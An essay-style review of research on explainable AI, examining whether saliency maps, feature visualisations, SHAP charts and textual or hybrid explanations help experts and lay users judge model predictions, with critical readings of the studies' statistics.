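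Maps of the plain gradient, which is the sensitivity of the output to each pixel, passed the test. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the network had become useless. The researchers found the same problem when they combined it with GradCAM.

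Two other methods, integrated gradients and a simpler one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, could easily mislead a person who only looked at the maps. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the prediction.

The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In the standard images of handwritten digits, the background pixels are black and have a value of zero. The product is therefore zero there whatever the network has learned, and only the digit can appear in the map. A viewer sees a map in the shape of a 3 and concludes that the network relied on the 3, although the shape came from the image.

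In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a network could only memorise them. The network did no better than guessing on new images, but some methods still produced maps that plausibly highlighted the digit. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. They also showed that an edge detector, which traces outlines and uses no trained model, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

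The researchers did not ask experts to judge the maps, so this is only indirect evidence of an illusion among experts. But people who knew machine learning well had invented these methods and used them widely, and a fairly simple test would have exposed the problem.

The test also has weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that its results depend on the images and the task. When a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight that object, because there is little else to highlight. The researchers made images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed the test.

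Passing a weight-randomisation check doesn't prove that a map is correct either, so researchers can be too easily satisfied with the check, as users can be with a chart. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the researchers randomised the weights of their own model, found that the maps changed a great deal, and suggested that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a method that drew a different random blob for every set of weights would also pass.

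### Images of what a unit detects

A saliency map explains one output, while a feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit in the network responds to in general. To make one, a researcher starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible. If the result looks like feathers, a viewer may naturally conclude that the unit detects feathers.

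Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's feature visualisation can show something entirely different from what the unit responds to in photographs. They gave a network a small circuit that could tell photographs from synthetic images. The altered unit responded to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts in synthetic images, so its feature visualisation, itself a synthetic image, showed a doughnut. With a small change, the researchers could make it show the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer only reduced the network's accuracy on photographs from 69.1% to 68.7%.

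Few people would sabotage a network like this, so the researchers also examined an ordinary one. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. However, in the first two-thirds of the network, visualisations and photographs of the same class produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity increased only in the last third.

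Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. A feature visualisation shows roughly where a unit's response is highest, and a second one can show where it is lowest. Suppose the response is 1 for the first image and 0 for the second. Among the possible networks that fit both images, some would respond to a new photograph with 0.1 and others with 0.9. Unless viewers already know a lot about the network, they can't be sure even whether the response will be closer to the highest or the lowest. The two loan models that produced identical bars presented the same problem on a smaller scale.

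A method can still be useful without a guarantee, though. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could use feature visualisations. Participants saw visualisations for part of a network and had to pick which of two photographs would strongly activate that part. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When they instead saw photographs that strongly activated that part, they were right 92% of the time.

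The two results are compatible because Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by choosing test photographs with extremely high or low activations. People can use an example of peak activation to tell which of two extreme photographs is closer to it, even if they can't say much about the photographs in between.

A second experiment, with 23 people, compared lay participants with experts, who had at least some familiarity with this type of network. To the researchers' surprise, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and matching pictures may depend more on visual skill than on knowledge of machine learning. There was also no sign of an illusion. In the first experiment, people were faster and more confident with the photographs, and they also did better with them. But they were told after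 every answer whether it was right, and users of explanations seldom get that feedback.

Researchers now use related displays for language models. A feature dashboard lists the passages of text that most strongly activate a feature, which here means a pattern inside the model, not one of its inputs. An attribution graph shows features as points and their influence on one another as lines leading to the model's answer. Someone who sees twenty passages about bridges on a dashboard will probably call the pattern a "bridge feature", even if it also responds weakly to hundreds of passages about something else. The high scores in Borowski and colleagues' study give little reason for confidence here, because participants never had to predict such weaker responses. A better test would ask both novices and the people who build these dashboards to predict how strongly a feature responds to ordinary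 passages and to rate their confidence in each answer.

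## Does knowing the subject matter help?

Many machine learning practitioners accepted charts of faulty data because they could think of a reason for the patterns. People who know the subject should find it easier to tell when a reason like this is wrong. Suppose a bar plot shows that a missed payment lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default. An experienced loan officer knows that borrowers who miss payments default more often, and will suspect the model, the data or the chart. Someone new to lending who doesn't know this can only judge whether the chart looks sensible.

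However, the loan officer can only check whether an explanation is true of borrowers, not whether it is true of the model. A heat map might highlight a tumour even though the model relied on a label in the corner of the image. A radiologist, who would also have looked at the tumour, may take the map as proof that the model reasons like a radiologist. If the map highlighted the label instead, the radiologist might wrongly blame the map rather than the model, as some of the data scientists did.

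Expertise should therefore help most when an explanation contains a factual mistake, and could do harm when an explanation matches what the expert expects.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Experts and novices are usually different people, who may differ in many ways besides knowledge. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided this problem by giving the same 96 people a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. The participants were native English speakers in the United States, Britain or Ireland. A neural network classified familiar handwritten digits in one part of the experiment and digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka, in the other.

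Before each part, participants saw a typical image of each digit with its name. They then saw the network's classifications, each explained with three similar images from its training data. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each classification was correct and how helpful the explanation was. The network was about 96% accurate, but the researchers chose the classifications so that 9 of the 21 in each part were wrong.

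| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications that people recognised as correct | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct classifications | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for errors | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on each correct classification | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent on each error | 15.4 | 15.4 |

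The percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. If so, most people who gave a non-neutral rating to a Kannada error thought the network was right.

Participants caught far fewer errors with Kannada digits than with familiar ones, but rated the explanations for the network's errors on Kannada digits no less helpful. They rated explanations for errors 1.28 points less helpful than explanations for correct classifications when the digits were familiar, but only 0.66 points less helpful when the digits were Kannada. Trust and satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the two scripts. This is close to illusory satisfaction, since people remained about as satisfied when they were much less able to tell whether the network was right.

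Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't show this because everyone saw explanations. It shows that people without subject knowledge miss errors, though they might have missed just as many without the similar images used as explanations. These images can also influence people who have a lifetime of practice with the material. In an earlier experiment with familiar digits, Kenny and colleagues found that people judged the network's errors as less incorrect when they were shown similar images than when they were not.

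The gap in knowledge was also much larger than the one between a junior and a senior doctor. Everyone in the study had read ordinary digits since childhood and had only just seen the Kannada ones.

### Birdwatchers who recognise the photographs

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations that matched the AI's answer could mislead experts. They used a bird-identification quiz to divide 136 people into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

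Each participant named the bird species in 12 photographs. After each one, they saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and could change their own answer. About half of the participants saw visual explanations, each with three photographs of similar birds. The others saw textual explanations, each a sentence about features such as the colour of the bird's head. The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about the other six, and half of the explanations in each group of six were incorrect.

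The researchers counted a set of three photographs as correct if they all showed the species the AI had named, even if the AI was wrong. The photographs had no labels, so only someone who recognised the birds could tell whether they matched the AI's answer.

This ability sometimes misled the experts. When they had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three matched. An expert who recognises that all three photographs show the species the AI named still has to check whether the bird in question belongs to that species. The correctness of the textual explanations made much less difference, and in the opposite direction.

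Some of the 28-point gap may exist because the mismatched photographs helped experts. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. An expert could get the right answer from an explanation that the researchers counted as incorrect.

We can't tell from this experiment whether novices are misled in this way less often, because they rarely had a right answer to give up. On their own, the non-experts named only about 6% to 8% of the birds correctly. Each of the 53 non-experts saw six wrong predictions, so they would have had a right answer to abandon only about 23 times in the whole experiment.

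The final scores show another advantage of subject knowledge:

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, textual explanations | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, visual explanations | 8% | 43% |
| Experts, textual explanations | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, visual explanations | 46% | 55% |

The non-experts gained far more than the experts, but copying every answer from the AI would have given a score of 50%. Non-experts nearly reached this score when the explanations were correct, but scored 43% with text and 37% with photographs when they were incorrect. Mismatched photographs may have made them doubt the AI, but they had no better answer of their own. The experts scored higher than the AI because they could sometimes correct it.

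These differences between experts and non-experts are only suggestive. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant difference in how the correctness of explanations affected the two groups' final scores, even at a significance threshold of p < 0.1.

### Doctors who trust a good description

Medical knowledge did not prevent overreliance in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with help from an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a textual explanation and 20 with both.

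Three expert radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they judged whether the explanation pointed to findings that would be relevant to that suggestion. An explanation could therefore be rated largely correct even if it supported a wrong diagnosis. For instance, it might describe a real shadow on the lung as a sign of pneumonia when the shadow had another cause.

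When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text explanations than with saliency maps. The problem was worst when the text was mostly correct. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. They could check the description against the X-ray, and they may have taken a good match as a sign that the diagnosis was right too.

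When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were also more likely to accept its suggestion if the explanation was text rather than a saliency map, which made them 6.6 points more accurate with text. The gains and losses cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. If the AI had made more mistakes, the same tendency to agree would have reduced the text readers' accuracy more.

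The effect of the saliency maps depended more on their quality. A good map for a wrong suggestion, or a bad map for a right one, made participants 4.9 points less accurate than having no explanation. But bad maps could also be useful warnings. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated worse maps as more useful. A doctor who sees a map highlight an irrelevant part of the chest has a reason to doubt the suggestion, but someone who can't read an X-ray wouldn't know the area was irrelevant.

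Participants nevertheless ranked text highest on average and saliency maps lowest, slightly below no explanation. They estimated that the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. These participants, who had medical training, preferred text but made more mistakes with it when the AI was wrong. Adding a saliency map to the text reduced this overreliance. In Szymanski and colleagues' 2021 experiment, lay users preferred visual explanations but did worse with them than with text.

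Some of these differences were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The three radiologists also agreed only moderately about which suggestions were right, so participants may have made fewer mistakes than the figures imply. The study does show that a fair amount of medical knowledge was not enough, but it can't show whether more would have helped, because it included neither specialist radiologists nor lay people.

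### Journalists and crowd workers

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. They asked 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists to judge the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with a rating from a simulated AI. One group saw only the rating. Another also saw a readability score and coloured highlights on emotional language and on claims relevant to the item's truthfulness. A third saw the rating with a textual explanation. Because people had prepared the highlights and explanations, these were probably better than a real system's.

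The AI's ratings raised the crowd workers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, while the journalists' accuracy hardly changed, from 88% to 89%. The researchers had deliberately given two of the eight items the wrong rating. Both groups became less accurate on these two items after seeing the AI's rating, but the journalists moved towards it much less.

This is fairly good evidence that subject expertise makes people less likely to follow bad advice. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the comparison combines people who saw explanations with people who saw only the rating. The journalists may simply have been more confident in their own judgement.

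Journalists were already right 88% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and the AI barely increased their accuracy. They still found both kinds of explanation more useful than the rating alone. This could be illusory satisfaction among experts, but an explanation that confirms a correct judgement may also be useful to a journalist who has to defend it to an editor.

Only about nine journalists used each version of the system, too few to reveal any but very large differences. The finding that the versions did not affect the journalists' performance is therefore only weak evidence that they had no effect.

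Schmitt and colleagues also conclude that textual explanations brought crowd workers close to the level of experts. With highlights, the journalists were significantly more accurate than the crowd workers (p = 0.02). The difference was not significant with text (p = 0.32), but it was also not significant without explanations (p = 0.06). With so few journalists, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups were equally accurate.

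### Feeling knowledgeable about a subject

The participants in this experiment also rated their own media literacy, including their ability to check sources and recognise misinformation. Crowd workers gave themselves an average of 5.73 out of 7 and journalists 5.67, but the journalists had been 15 percentage points more accurate before seeing the AI's ratings. If the researchers had sorted people by these self-ratings, they would have missed the difference between the groups.

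A similar problem affects the experiments in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), which tested whether four types of explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The two tasks were predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and predicting forest cover. Wang and Yin chose them because people believe they know more about one than the other.

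Most people have opinions about crime and few have any about forest cover, but having opinions about crime doesn't mean that someone can predict who will reoffend. Any difference between the tasks could come from knowledge, confidence, or something else, such as how much people care about the outcome. Ford and Keane's digits are a better test of whether knowledge matters, because the participants could certainly read one script and not the other.

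### Medical students and the meaning of a bar

Subject knowledge also has limited use when people don't know what the numbers in a chart mean. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1. Both explained the predictions of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

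Occlusion-1 sets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others unchanged, and measures how much the prediction changes. In the earlier loan example, the predicted risk falls by 40 percentage points without the missed payment, so Occlusion-1 would assign it 40 points, whereas SHAP assigns it 25. Many people mistakenly think SHAP values measure this change in the prediction.

The disadvantage of Occlusion-1 is that its numbers don't add up to the prediction. One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, had a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing and 28.7 to age. The six features in the explanation contributed about 108 points in total. The total is so large because the features interact, and taking away any of the main ones removes much of the risk.

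Participants saw SHAP values as a chart and Occlusion-1 values either as a chart or as sentences. A short note with each explanation stated what the percentages meant. On a later page, participants had to pick the correct meaning from four descriptions, so guessing would have given 25%. Converting the study's odds into percentages gives these results for a typical participant:

| | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
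|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the medical students, at 39%, did reliably better than guessing, and neither group did significantly better with one method than with the other. Most of the students could not recognise what the percentages meant, yet they rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at 6.18 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.62 for the public.

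Participants may have had something other than the chart's calculations in mind when they rated their understanding. Most could name the most important feature, and the medical students did so more often than the public. Medical students can also see at once why difficulty swallowing would matter for cancer of the oesophagus. This knowledge may make a chart feel clear even to someone who doesn't know how its bars were calculated.

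The students were about 22 and lacked the experience of practising doctors, and the test may have been too hard to reveal differences between the groups. Still, years of clinical work would teach a doctor more about cancer, not about averages over combinations of features, so experience with charts and statistics might help more.

### Junior and senior clinicians

Several recent clinical studies do vary experience. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), six radiologists assessed mammograms with and without an AI that scored 52.9 on its own. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and take account of both missed cases and false alarms:

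| Experience | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 36.5 | 52.5 |
| 6–10 years | 46.1 | 56.4 |
| More than 10 years | 51.1 | 55.0 |

The junior radiologists gained the most, but with the AI's help they scored almost exactly what they would have scored by copying it. The non-expert birdwatchers showed the same pattern. The more experienced radiologists did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone, so they must have added something. With only six participants, though, one unusually good or bad radiologist could change the pattern.

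*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found a similar result for chest X-rays. Reports prefilled by AI raised novice readers' accuracy to the level of more experienced readers.

AI help can also make junior doctors more confident. In *OncoVision* (2025), another mammography study, it raised junior radiologists' confidence from 0.75–0.79 to about 0.9, slightly above the 0.88 that senior radiologists reported without help. If this confidence came mainly from having an answer to copy, the juniors could feel as sure as senior radiologists without having learned to read the images any better.

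None of these three studies separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. To do that, a study would have to give both junior and senior doctors the AI's answer, and give only some of them an explanation as well. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating both before and after they saw the AI's output, so the researchers could tell when people changed their minds. But the heat map appeared together with the AI's prediction and its confidence score, and any of the three could have caused the change.

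Experiments that do isolate the explanation's effect have found it to be small. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. When explanations led the surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong. The review also found that clinicians generally rate heat maps positively.

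Explanations somewhat helped the 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, whose average accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. The average rose even though explanations made 20 of them less accurate. Another 34 became more accurate, and the rest did equally well either way.

Senior doctors may want heat maps even more than junior ones do. In the survey *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 79% of senior radiologists and 65% of residents (doctors still in specialist training) considered them essential. The samples were small, and the survey covered only what people wanted. Still, the senior radiologists' interest suggests that heat maps don't appeal mainly to people who can't judge them.

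### What else separates experts from novices

Experts may do better because they are more motivated, rather than because they know more. The journalists came from media outlets working with the research institute, and may have cared more about the result than crowd workers completing one paid task among many. Some of the birdwatchers came from conservation groups and birding forums. People like these might study an explanation carefully even if the subject were new to them.

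Experts also start out more accurate, which makes their improvements hard to compare with those of novices. A journalist who is right 88% of the time can gain at most 12 percentage points, while a crowd worker who is right 73% of the time can gain 27. A larger gain for the crowd worker therefore doesn't show that explanations suit novices better or that experts ignore them.

Job titles are an imperfect measure of knowledge too. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between radiographers, who take medical images, and students. The radiographers varied widely in experience, and a newly qualified one may know little more than a final-year student.

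Small groups of experts make it harder to tell whether explanations affect experts and novices differently. A researcher has to compare two effects, which takes about four times as many people as detecting one effect of the same size, and few researchers can recruit enough radiologists or journalists for that.

A good alternative is to give knowledge to randomly chosen novices. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which people without expertise invested in loans with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some of them also received information about why each factor mattered to the decision. Those who did made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and trusted the AI less. Differences in motivation or recruitment can't explain their greater caution, although a few facts about lending are no substitute for years of experience.

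## Does adding text to a visual explanation help?

Text beside a chart could tell lay users how to read it and supply the kind of facts that made people more cautious in Dikmen and Burns's lending experiment. In their 2021 experiment, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert found that lay users did worse with the visual explanation they preferred, then tried adding text in the second part.

The researchers combined their two earlier explanations into a hybrid, probably a partial dependence plot with written documentation. People, particularly lay users, showed significantly better understanding with the hybrid than with the visual explanation, and the hybrid was no harder to use.

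However, lay users had already done better with text alone than with the chart, so a gain from the hybrid over the chart shows that the text helped, but not that the chart was still worth including. Suppose they answered 45% of the questions correctly with the chart, 60% with the text, and 60% with the hybrid. The hybrid score would be 15 points higher than the chart score even if everyone had read the text and ignored the chart.

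### When two formats do better than one

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) compared a combined verbal and visual explanation with each format alone in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of possible facts joined by arrows, with a calculation that updates the probability of each fact when someone learns another. In one of the test networks, visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen could cause an invented skin condition. People who visited the beach were also more likely to use the sunscreen. Learning that someone had used the sunscreen therefore made the condition more likely, both because the sunscreen might have caused it and because the person was more likely to have visited the beach.

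The visual explanation coloured each arrow by how much difference it made and animated the routes one after another. The verbal explanation gave almost identical information in phrases such as "greatly increases". The 124 participants saw the visual explanation, the verbal one, both or neither, with about 30 people in each group. The researchers made two versions of each network with different right answers, so that common sense would not be enough to answer correctly.

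All three groups that saw explanations did better than the group that saw none on questions about how much a fact changed the probability, by which route, and how one fact altered the influence of another. People who saw both formats also did better than people who saw only text on questions about routes, and better than people who saw only the picture on questions about the size of a fact's effect. That seems reasonable, since arrows make a route easier to follow, and "moderately increases" is easier to interpret than a shade of green.

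This is better evidence for hybrids than the 2021 result, though the combination showed an advantage in two of the eight planned comparisons. The participants were also unusually well prepared. They had to pass a tutorial on Bayesian networks, practised with the type of explanation they would use, and earned 25p for every right answer. Half of them spent at least 54 minutes on the study, and few people will spend that long on an explanation of a loan decision.

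Adding text to a visual explanation may not help without this much preparation. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of a system that makes recommendations to a group by combining its members' preferences. Neither text alone nor text with a graph significantly improved tested or perceived understanding compared with no explanation. The content of a combined explanation also matters. Kayser and colleagues found that combined explanations made clinicians more accurate when good explanations came with good advice and poor ones with bad advice.

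### A hybrid that people with chronic pain preferred

Szymanski and colleagues (2023) studied hybrid explanations for lay users but measured only opinions. They tested an app for people with chronic pain. Users recorded a flare-up, including their reactions and thoughts, and the app recommended exercises or information. It chose these using rules the researchers had developed with ergonomists and other health specialists, not a trained model.

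For someone who had felt scared during a flare-up, the app might recommend mindfulness. The visual explanation listed all the themes the app had found in the person's entry and highlighted negative emotions as the most important. The textual explanation said that the app had detected negative emotions, which make people feel pain more strongly, and that mindfulness can reduce these emotions. The hybrid explanation showed both. Unlike the two formats in the Bayesian network experiment, the visual and textual explanations contained different information, since only the text gave a medical reason.

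The researchers recruited 291 people who had recently had chronic pain, and kept the 262 who completed every questionnaire and passed an attention check. The app first showed 119 of them a visual explanation and 143 a textual one. Everyone then recorded a different flare-up and saw a hybrid of the two. When the hybrid added text to a visual explanation, 83.7% preferred it, compared with 73.7% when it added a visual to text. The rest of each group preferred the single explanation, so these figures seem to leave out people with no preference.

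People's reasons also suggest that the text contributed more. Among those who had started with the visual explanation, 82 said the added text made the hybrid more insightful. Among those who had started with text, 50 said this about the added visual, and 35 said it made the explanation more engaging. Some people mistook the visual explanation for a summary of what they had entered.

The ten-point difference between the groups is weaker evidence, because a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Szymanski and colleagues still note that it goes against their 2021 finding that lay users preferred visual explanations. They suggest that people managing their health need information more than an attractive display. But the visual was also much simpler than a partial dependence plot, and the text gave advice about pain, which is more useful to a patient than a description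 of a curve. Any of these differences could have changed people's preferences.

Everyone saw the hybrid second, after they had practiced with the app and seen half of the hybrid's content. They may have preferred it partly because it was new or because they now knew what to look for.

The bigger problem is that the researchers did not test understanding. A person might like the hybrid because it explained the recommendation, or because it looked thorough. The researchers knew the app's rules, so they could easily have checked by asking participants what the app would recommend to someone who had stopped all activity instead of feeling scared. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that understanding should be measured and that lay users can misunderstand a system without knowing it. Without that measurement, an 84% preference for a hybrid does not rule out widespread illusory satisfaction.

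### People who enjoy thinking hard

Participants also rated each explanation on five qualities, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. They compared people with a low and a high need for cognition. The table shows how much higher or lower each half rated the hybrid than the single explanation:

| | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.9 | −4.0 |
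| Transparency | +1.9 | −3.7 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| Satisfaction | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| Usefulness | +1.6 | −3.9 |

The two halves differed significantly on trust, transparency and usefulness, but none of these differences would remain significant after correcting for the five qualities tested. The differences, if real, are puzzling because people who enjoy thinking might be expected to welcome more information. The researchers suggest that these people want extra information mainly when they disagree with a recommendation, and most participants agreed with the ones they received.

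Both halves nevertheless preferred the hybrid by about the same amount, so people with a high need for cognition tended to choose the explanation they had rated as less trustworthy, transparent and useful.

Personality had a much larger effect than format. People who described themselves as easy to satisfy gave the explanations an average trust rating of 71.5, compared with 56.4 from people who were harder to please. Their satisfaction ratings were also about 12 points higher. Ratings partly reflect the person giving them, so researchers comparing novices' and experts' satisfaction need to check that one group isn't just more generous.

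### Two accounts of the same experiment

The 2023 paper reports that the hybrid was rated significantly higher on only one of the five qualities, usefulness. The abstract of the journal version, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), reports that the hybrid significantly increased all five. The abstract appears to describe the same experiment, with 262 participants and the same two personality traits, but does not explain the difference.

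The differences in trust, transparency and persuasiveness in 2023 would not have been significant even without the statistical correction. The researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, here five, up to a maximum of 1. The corrected values for these three measures were all 1.00, so the original values must have been at least 0.20.

Combining the text-first and visual-first groups would make small effects easier to detect, but probably would not explain the change. In the 2023 figures, both halves of the sample found the hybrid less satisfying than the single explanation. The halves leave out about a tenth of participants, mostly those with a moderate need for cognition, but their opinions would have had to be very different to make the overall result a significant gain.

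The 2023 results are also hard to reconcile. The gain in usefulness was highly significant (p < 0.001), yet the average change was slightly positive in one half and more negative in the other. A rank-based test can disagree with averages if many people give slightly higher ratings and a few give much lower ones, but the gap here is large enough to need an explanation. The preference for the hybrid appears in both versions and deserves more confidence than any claim about trust or satisfaction.

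### Text that makes a system seem more capable

People may take fluent text added to a visual explanation as a sign that the system is competent, instead of using it to correct what they have misunderstood. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Illusion of Competence* with systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in a sentence.

Participants always saw the pictures in colour, but for half of the questions the researchers secretly gave the system a greyscale copy. They chose only questions that the system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so the missing colour caused every error. When one system was asked to compare the number of large yellow shiny objects with the number of metal ones, it gave the wrong answer and justified it by citing a yellow cylinder, although its copy contained no yellow.

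Eighty people saw only the answers, and another eighty also saw the explanations. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, that it understood the scene, and that it was competent overall. These are the average ratings for the greyscale pictures:

| | Answer only | Answer with textual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
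| Recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations significantly raised every rating, including the one for colour. The higher ratings for shapes may have been justified, because an explanation that correctly mentions a cylinder reveals something that the wrong answer didn't. The higher rating for colour can't be justified this way, because the system had no colour information. It could only guess, for instance that trees are green, and these guesses made it seem able to see colour.

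"Illusion of competence" is still a strong name for this result. Even with explanations, average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale, so most people could tell that something was wrong. They also kept rating colour recognition lower than shape recognition. But the explanations should have helped them identify the fault, and instead led them to give higher ratings to the one ability the system lacked.

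The experiment suggests that adding a plausible sentence to a visual explanation isn't enough to keep it from misleading people. It doesn't show that text is more misleading than a visual explanation, because none of the participants saw a chart or heat map.

### Prose written from SHAP values

Language models can now write such sentences from a prediction and its SHAP values. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople reported that SHAP charts were easier to understand with general explanatory text, and easier still with text tailored to the context. Some participants also valued having the text in their native language.

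Domain experts seem to like the combination too. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated SHAP plots with narrative summaries the most interpretable. Those plots also grouped the contributions by symptom instead of showing a bar for every word, as the standard plots did, so the summaries were not the only improvement. Neither result shows whether anyone understood the model better.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether this kind of prose improves judgements, using language models as judges in place of lay readers. They trained a model to predict a French household's weekly electricity use from figures such as its use in earlier weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both already dated by 2026, turned the SHAP values into up to six bullet points and then served as the judges.

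In one experiment, the judges estimated how large the error in each prediction was, by choosing one of four bands, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always had the SHAP values and general figures on the model's accuracy. Some also received prose about the prediction, and others received placebic prose, which described a different week:

| Prose | Correct answers | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
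| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Prose about the right week raised confidence significantly without a detectable gain in accuracy. Prose about a different week raised it somewhat less, and this increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, increased confidence. Their results are compatible with this, but the confidence intervals don't rule out an effect of content as well.

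The accuracy results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they appear. Of the 60 predictions, 29 belonged in the same band, so a judge that always chose that band would have scored 48%, slightly above all three results in the table. SHAP values show how the model reached a prediction but not how far that prediction is from the truth, so even a perfect explanation of them might not have helped with this task.

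In a fairer test, the judges had to say whether the model's prediction would rise, fall or stay about the same if its three most influential inputs changed. They were right 53% of the time without added text and 58% with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the text may still give a useful improvement.

The most worrying result came from predictions based on corrupted data. The researchers made the household's earlier electricity use look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The judges flagged 30% of these predictions as unreliable without prose, but only 15% with it. The prose accurately described how the model had used the false figures, which made a bad prediction sound reasonable. The judges were also slightly more likely to accept sound predictions when they had prose, so it seems to have made them more accepting overall.

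A language model that reports a confidence of 4 may not resemble a person who feels confident, so these results can't establish how lay users would react. But the wrong-week control would be easy to repeat with people, and would be a good addition to any study that claims a hybrid is better because participants liked it.

### What the text has to add

Suppose a bank adds this sentence to the chart with two 25-point bars: "The missed payment raised the risk by 25 points, and the new job raised it by 25 points." Someone who dislikes charts will find the sentence easier to read, but it adds no information. A loan officer will still subtract 25 from 60 and expect a risk of 35% without the missed payment, but the model would give 20%.

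Instructions for reading the chart, such as where the bars start and what the colours mean, should prevent some basic mistakes, but a definition may not be enough to prevent harder ones. Rago and colleagues put a short note on what the percentages meant next to their explanations, but most participants still could not identify that meaning afterwards.

A more useful addition would be: "These two factors raise the risk much more together than separately. Without the missed payment, the predicted risk would be 20%." This answers the officer's likely question and corrects a mistake that is easy to make when reading the bars.

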